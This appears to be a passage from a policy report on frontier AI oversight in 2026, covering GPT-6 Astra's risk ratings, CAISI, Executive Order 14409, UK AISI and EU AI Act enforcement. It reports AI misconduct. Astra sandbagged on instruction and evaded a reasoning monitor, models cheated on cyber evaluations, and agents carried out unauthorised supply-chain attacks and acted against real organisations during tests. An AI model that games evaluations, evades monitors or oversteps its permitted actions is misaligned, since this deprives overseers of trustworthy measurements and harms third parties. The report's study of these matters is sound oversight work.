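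OpenAI was similarly cautious in scoring its biology tests of Astra. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold OpenAI took from experts. Because the model had refused to answer many of the questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a success, which came to 90%. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, though two of the four may have become too easy. OpenAI treats the model as High.

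For cyber skills, OpenAI had earlier decided to plan "as though each new model could reach 'High'", according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is another reason for caution. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the test does not show that it would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model did try.

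Because developers may assign these ratings as a precaution, "High" can mean either that a model has the ability or that the developer could not rule it out. Governments that rely on the ratings need the underlying results to know which.

### How the five triggers compare

| Trigger | Can outsiders check it? | Does it apply before release? | Does it cover internal use? | Can a developer game it? | Does it go out of date? |
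|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Only roughly, unless the developer publishes the number | Yes, from the start of training in California | Yes in California; unclear in the EU | Partly, by relying on computing at run time | Quickly, as training gets more efficient |
| Measured capability | Only with access to the model | Only if someone tests in time | Yes for OpenAI's Critical level | Yes, through weak testing or by rewriting the level | Slowly, but the tests behind it wear out fast |
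| Expected harm | Hardly, because it depends on a forecast | Yes | Yes in California | Yes, through optimistic assumptions | Hardly |
| Company size | Usually, from accounts or press reports | Yes | Yes | Only a little, since affiliates count | Slowly |
| Official designation | Only if the body publishes its decision | Yes, if the body knows about the model | Depends on the rule | Yes, by not taking part where the scheme is voluntary | Only if the body stops updating its test |

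It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers internal use, because the act excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Under Kwon and Casper's indirect reading, the act would still cover most working internal models.

Compute and revenue thresholds work early but don't measure what a model can do, while the capability tests that do measure it come late and need the developer's cooperation. It makes sense to use compute and revenue to find the developers and then test their models, and the EU act roughly follows this order. California's law identifies developers by compute and revenue but then leaves them to set their own capability thresholds.

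### GPT-6 Astra as an example

OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute. The system card describes the training only in general terms, and no public estimate exists for any closed model from 2026. Astra very probably exceeded both legal thresholds, because OpenAI has published a framework for meeting its duties in the EU and California, and it would have little need for one if its best models fell below those thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell when Astra crossed them or by how much.

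Much more is public about measured capability. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. The self-improvement rating is based partly on a test in which the model solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research.

The cyber rating required judgment. In the browser test, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra first broke a version that lacked some of the usual protections, then needed another 12 hours to break the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. These results are impressive, but two targets are limited evidence that Astra meets a definition requiring "many" systems.

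Irregular, the outside tester, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, though OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that. Another company with the same results could have defended a High rating, so OpenAI's choice of Critical looks cautious.

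The rating also came late. Staff were using Astra by 1 August, at least six days before the first warning. OpenAI then paused internal work that did not meet its stricter controls, but continued smaller-scale training. On 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Its policy required a halt until it had specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI's August warning and September confirmation do not include the date it specified them, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether it followed its policy.

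On expected harm, OpenAI considered scenarios that include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. The financial scenario would exceed California's $1 billion figure. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report, so the public doesn't know how likely the company thinks such events are with its safeguards in place. OpenAI clearly meets the revenue test, since it earns many times $500 million a year.

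The US government also does not appear to have said publicly whether it has designated Astra as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for defining the term, six days before OpenAI's warning. Astra is an obvious candidate because its own developer rates it Critical for cyber. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini expected designation to work as a classified intelligence function, so we can't infer anything from the lack of an announcement. The government can also intervene without a formal threshold. In June, five weeks before the deadline, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

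## Does the United States government monitor frontier capabilities?

The US government tests some frontier models itself, but it depends on developers to provide unreleased ones, and since June 2026 it has published few of its findings. The Commerce Department's CAISSI (called CAISI until the autumn) has done most of the testing. In June the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, became separately responsible for deciding which models are exceptionally good at hacking. No federal law requires developers to give either body access to their models.

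### Testing by agreement

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Early in President Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It got its current name after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that has agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

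CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so it signs agreements with them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

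Under the May agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026)). Access without safeguards is the most useful term for tracking the capability ceiling, because safeguards like Fable 5's can hide a model's hacking ability from testers.

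The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The May agreements added more developers, but Meta was not part of either set.

Within weeks, the White House had the May announcement removed from the centre's website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, says officials wanted the announcement taken down while they finished an executive order on frontier models. The report doesn't suggest that the agreements lapsed.

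### What the centre published, and the halt in June

CAISI's best-known public evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones. An early one, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American models in performance, cost and security. In April 2026 the centre tested a newer model, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put about eight months behind the frontier. That is twice the average lag that Epoch AI measured for the best open-weight models at around the same time, though the two estimates used different models and tests.

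The comparison covers only publicly released models. Mythos Preview already existed that April but was not among them. Including unreleased models would probably lengthen the estimated lag, because American developers had models as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro in-house before they sold them. The public can therefore learn from these evaluations how Chinese models compare with American products, but can learn very little about the most capable American models.

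In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the new executive order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose own models CAISI tests, argued for preserving CAISI's power.

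The halt was only partial at first. CAISI and its British counterpart jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, and CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came out in September. Both models have open weights, so CAISI can test them without anyone's permission. The public got no comparable reports on unreleased American models, for which CAISI depends on confidential access.

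### The centre in November 2026

The centre had stopped publishing research by November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

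The centre's budget has been $10 million a year for three years, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a 2026 budget of about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. This largely explains why it puts the British budget at almost six times the American one rather than eight. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

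Frontier testing can easily use up a budget of this size. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on one search for flaws in the Linux kernel. If the centre had to pay for the computing itself, a test on that scale would take 12% of its regular annual funding. Developers can provide free access, but then the government relies on them for computing as well as models.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science adviser, told a House committee in July that the centre could use more money. He said that experts who can test models earn much more in the private sector, and that he wants the centre to attract them for limited "tours of duty". A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, which would still be only about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks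 the centre will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount.

The centre faces obstacles besides money. According to Transformer, it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. It appears to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government's June export order took the model offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer also found that developers credited UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though they may have left out confidential findings.

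Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that displease the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

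The June episode partly supports the second group, since the centre's distance from the White House did little to increase its influence. But an evaluator that reports to political appointees and publishes nothing is hard to check. If officials pressed the staff to change a conclusion about a withheld model, outsiders would have no earlier report to compare it with. Publishing its findings would reduce that risk even if the reporting line stayed the same.

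### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Three departments lead the work under Section 3, which covers frontier models: the Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order's text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI.

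The agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The benchmark covers no other kind of ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it could automate AI research or help someone design a new pathogen. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies include thresholds in both areas.

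Under the second part of the framework, developers may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the trusted partners who will use it early. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

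A developer cannot refuse the label, even if it declines to share its model. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that the NSA applies a test that developers can neither see nor contest. He is right about the agency's formal power, but in practice the NSA needs access to a model to test it. It can buy access to a commercial product with the safeguards on, or download an open-weight model, but it normally needs the developer's help to test a model that has never been available outside the company.

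The order came with no new money, and any president can revoke it, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI.

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. The memorandum directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Daily use gives the government another way to learn what a model can do. But according to the Wall Street Journal report, the memorandum's section on AI threats names security officials and leaves out CAISI.

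### Thirty days before what?

The order refers to a government access period of up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports instead say that the government gets access 30 days before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for instance, describes a programme for sharing models before they reach the public, and Breaking Defense writes of 30 days "prior to publication".

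Claude Mythos Preview, which predates the order, shows why the wording matters. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, and the first outside partners got it on 7 April. Under the order's wording, a full 30-day window before partner access would have opened on 8 March, 12 days after staff began using the model. If the window depended on public release instead, it would never have opened, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

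Thirty days is also the maximum, and a developer can offer just a week and still take part. METR's standard evaluation takes one to two weeks, so a month would be long enough for a similar set of tests, though METR's detailed review at Anthropic took eleven weeks. The period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it can't be set for a model that the company intends to use only internally. The developer of such a model may still approach the government under the provision for models in development, but has less reason to.

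An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. Trump refused to sign that draft in May, hours before a planned ceremony, telling reporters that he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

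Sacks's point is correct for Mythos Preview. If a 90-day review had begun on 24 February, the day staff started using the model, it would have ended on 25 May. Partners who got the model on 7 April would have waited another seven weeks. They were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software, so the delay would have left those flaws unfixed for longer. To avoid the delay, Anthropic would have had to give the government the model in early January, seven weeks before its own employees had it for general use.

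### The August framework

A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House arranged to brief companies on 4 August. That morning, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. The Croatian site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* cited Axios as reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The two reports are consistent if the final version differed from the draft.

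The White House did not publish the framework, Wang reported. According to tportal, only developers and researchers who needed the criteria for their work would get them. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. Withholding the framework goes further than the order, which classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the agencies to keep the terms of the voluntary programme secret.

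Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber ability, which matches the order's narrow scope. The White House told Axios that it was working with many more companies than the three best-known developers. But a company that missed the briefing could have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms it hadn't seen.

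In September the framework was still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place. The best public evidence that the process works is a statement from Sam Altman, who said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive".

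He did not say in that statement how long the government had the model, which version it got or what it concluded. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 30 days after the 4 August briefing, so a review under the finished framework could hardly have lasted the full 30-day period. It is also unclear who tested the model. Altman spoke of working with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, which may mean that CAISI did some of the testing.

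The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. Publication would let outsiders check how the government chooses models and what it asks of developers, but they would not learn how capable any model is unless the government published results too.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also directed the Treasury to set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, verify any that are found, and help distribute patches in order of urgency, working with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that choose to join. Without it, several organisations might use the same model to search the same program while other programs go unchecked.

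The clearinghouse could also provide a rough measure of AI capabilities. If participants recorded which model found each flaw, how long the search took and what it cost, officials could see whether newer models were finding more serious flaws for the same effort. The flaws would be in real software, which is harder for models to memorise than a public benchmark. However, the order doesn't require such records, and a rise in reports could also mean that more people were searching.

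Participants have a legal reason to hesitate. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that someone could later subpoena the vulnerability data for a lawsuit, and advises companies to make sure that existing legal protections cover what they share. The clearinghouse's funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the 2027 fiscal year.

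### Criticisms of the order, and the replies

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would make those systems attractive to attackers.

The first gap may be smaller in practice. Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary programmes with many participants will become a standard that other companies feel obliged to meet. Developers also know that the government has harsher tools. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. A company might reasonably prefer a confidential review to such restrictions. But this pressure works best on models officials already know about, and it gives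 a developer less reason to disclose a model it plans to keep internal.

Outsiders cannot judge how serious the second gap is while the threshold remains secret. The threshold might cover every major release or only one or two models a year. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the NSA does not have to take public comments on its criteria, though agencies usually do when they set standards.

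The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside body with the right expertise can catch it. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating, and with a classified test, outsiders would not know which scoring rule the NSA had chosen.

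The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as independent assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres work for government agencies and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they would gain nothing from a particular verdict. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order gives none.

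It acknowledges that another assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable. The delay matters more here than in most government testing because an extra week would use almost a quarter of a 30-day window. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark before any particular model arrived and reviewing only the individual results close to the threshold.

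There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. Models can memorise published tests, so a secret benchmark stays useful for longer. Developers who knew the exact threshold could stop just below it, and hostile governments could use detailed results to identify the models most worth stealing. These are reasons to withhold the test questions, the threshold and some of the findings. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the number of models reviewed and the names of companies that took part in a review months ago, which the government could publish without helping an attacker.

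There are also good reasons to move quickly. Defenders benefit from early access, as Glasswing's partners did, and a rival developer may release a similar model while officials are still testing. Sacks has warned that an overzealous process could slow innovation whichever agency runs it. But publishing a summary after a model's release would not delay anything, and the administration has not publicly explained why it publishes none.

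### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company promises internal controls to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, including the models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Under the accord, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports.

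In some ways this is broader than Executive Order 14409. It covers biological and chemical risks, and monitoring starts during training, well before a company would offer a model to partners. But the companies do the monitoring and report to their own boards, and the quoted commitments do not include sending any results to the government.

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the Accord creates no legal duties or penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and sets no technical standards for the auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a turn away from the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June, towards what the president called "self-policing". Both arrangements are voluntary, but the June order offers officials access to models.

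On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the announcement didn't specify what authority the group has or give it a role in enforcing the Accord.

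STL.News, relaying Reuters, reports that the Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. That period ends on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The group is also expected to look at how companies report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. Faster incident reports would help officials notice unexpected abilities, but only after a model had used them on a real system.

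The Force has no known laboratory or testing staff of its own, but it could probably obtain classified test results because Clayton heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. In the Associated Press report, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says Clayton's appointment shows that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. He worries that this will overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

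The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI. According to CNA, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

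These dates make the Accord easier to check, because by January reporters and members of Congress can ask each company who its auditor is. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so the first ones may start work before the standards are agreed. They will mainly judge whether a company's controls work, and could rate those controls excellent without telling anyone outside the company how capable its best model is.

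### Which arrangements produce government measurements?

CAISSI and the NSA are the two bodies that can give the government its own measurements of frontier models. CAISSI has published test results for several models and continued testing after the June halt. The NSA has the authority to test models and a classified benchmark, but the public record doesn't show how many it has tested. A developer's own test results, or an auditor's report to its board, may be accurate, but officials who rely on them are relying on information from the company rather than the government's own measurements.

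The government's own tests are also incomplete. Officials may know much more than the public about models that developers submit, especially about their hacking abilities, but no more than a journalist about a model that a company has not mentioned to anyone outside. The Commerce Department's agreements are the better way to learn about abilities other than hacking, but they depend on a small centre whose budget has not grown in three years.

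| Arrangement | What officials can see | When | Authority | Money and staff | What is public | Does it give the government its own measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's testing | Models that developers share, possibly without safeguards, and any open-weight model | Before and after release | Voluntary agreements | $10 million a year plus a loan; under a third of UK AISI's staff; no permanent head | Earlier evaluations, mainly of Chinese models; no new research as of November | Yes |
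| NSA benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability only | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, if the developer agrees | Executive order, with no licensing power | No new money in the order; staff numbers not public | The order, but not the framework, threshold or results | Yes, for models it can get |
| Treasury clearinghouse | Software flaws, including those found with AI | After someone finds a flaw | Executive order; companies join voluntarily | No specific funding request for 2027 | The task set out in the order | Only indirectly |
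| White House Accord | Whatever the companies choose to share | Companies monitor during training and deployment | Voluntary pledge | Companies provide the teams and hire the auditors | The one-page text and the dates agreed in December | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | What agencies and companies tell it | Report due around 1 February 2027 | Presidential announcement, with no stated powers | Four senior officials; budget not public | Its leaders and general tasks | No |

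## What do other governments and US states monitor?

Nearly all the models that developers held back in 2026 came from American companies, so other governments need those companies to share their models or report on them. Britain tests models by agreement with developers. The European Union has legal powers over companies that sell there, and it began using them in August. Some US states require reports. China checks models before they are released to the public there, mainly for the content they produce.

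### Britain tests by agreement

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. It cannot require developers to submit models, and only legislation could give it that power, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Developers submit them under voluntary agreements and get expert testing in return. Companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). The National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies also work with the institute to monitor threats.

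Governments sometimes get access to models well before launch. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has £360 million in government backing. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing, and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

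### What the institute tracks and publishes

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and draws on tests of more than 30 models. Testers normally ran each task ten times per model, then tracked the best score any model had reached by each date.

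In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Models' success rate on simplified tests of self-replication, the ability to copy themselves onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. On open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates averaged 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%.

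The report gives about eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time for cyber skills, and AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months by February. A one-hour horizon grows to about 2.8 hours in a year at the slower rate and to almost 6 hours at the faster one.

The report covers models released up to October 2025 and combines results without comparing developers, so staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) may know of stronger models than its published trends include. AISI also acknowledges that it may underestimate the ceiling. One reason, which it described in a summer 2026 blog post, is that standard tests limit how much computing an AI agent can use. Raising the limit changes both the agent's score and how fast the frontier appears to move. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

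AISI planned to publish the trends report regularly, but its blog had not announced a second edition by 26 October 2026. The blog had published separate evaluations of the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but not of Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Its September post on Astra was about the model's behaviour in simulations, where it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The public therefore has fewer British measurements of the strongest autumn models than of the strongest spring models.

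Testing such models also carries risks for the institute. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident, and described AISI's security changes so far and the work still to do.

### The White House request in September

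Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

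On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had helped stop CAISI's publications in June. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

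A US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Both accounts can be true if American officials finished reviewing Astra before AISI received it, which is possible because OpenAI had submitted it to them for review.

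A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. The British government said AISI continued to work closely with Washington and both companies. In a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, but wrote that its relationships still let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

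Reviewing a model at home first gives American officials time to fix their own systems before more people learn what it can do. But developers often leave little time for outside tests before release, and if American testers use most of it, British testers may get the model too late to affect the launch.

On 11 October, 17 days after the Politico report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the policy (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Google had announced Argon on 30 September, so his statement did not by itself show that AISI was getting models before launch again. Better evidence came in November,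 when AISI was among the outside organisations that tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release.

When asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, was more pessimistic, calling any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious" because the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

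Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, so developers could not choose to skip AISI. But the law would help much less if the US government barred a developer from sharing its model, as the June export order did with Anthropic's newest models. It would also not cover models that companies use only internally.

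Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. It could build up Britain's private testing industry around Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and do more research on verifying what AI systems do. On 13 October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier capabilities and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Sharing results spreads knowledge, but two governments can learn little about a model that neither can access.

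### What the EU requires, step by step

The EU's AI Act does not depend on agreements of this kind. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the compute threshold for systemic risk, or will reach it. Article 55 of the act then sets four duties. The provider has to:

1. evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
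2. assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
3. document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

The general-purpose code of practice gives the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. A signatory first writes a safety framework that describes the levels of risk at which it will act. For each model, it has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

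The signatory describes all this in a model report, which it generally gives the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It must update the report when the risks change materially. These reports are probably any European body's best regular source on frontier capabilities. But companies publish at most a summary, and a model that never goes on the EU market may not need a report.

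After a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, its deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It has two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can also require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales.

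### Questions from Brussels

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for learning about internal models.

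The summer's incidents soon became the main subject. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called a meeting of the act's scientific panel, whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office, on the panel's advice, asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

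On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which ones happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If so, even a company that obeys every reporting rule will miss some incidents, and so will the regulator.

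Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the act's exemption for research and development does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

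Under the official's reading, the Commission could act after an escape but would have little oversight of the experiment beforehand. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could claim the exemption more easily for its unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers already had.

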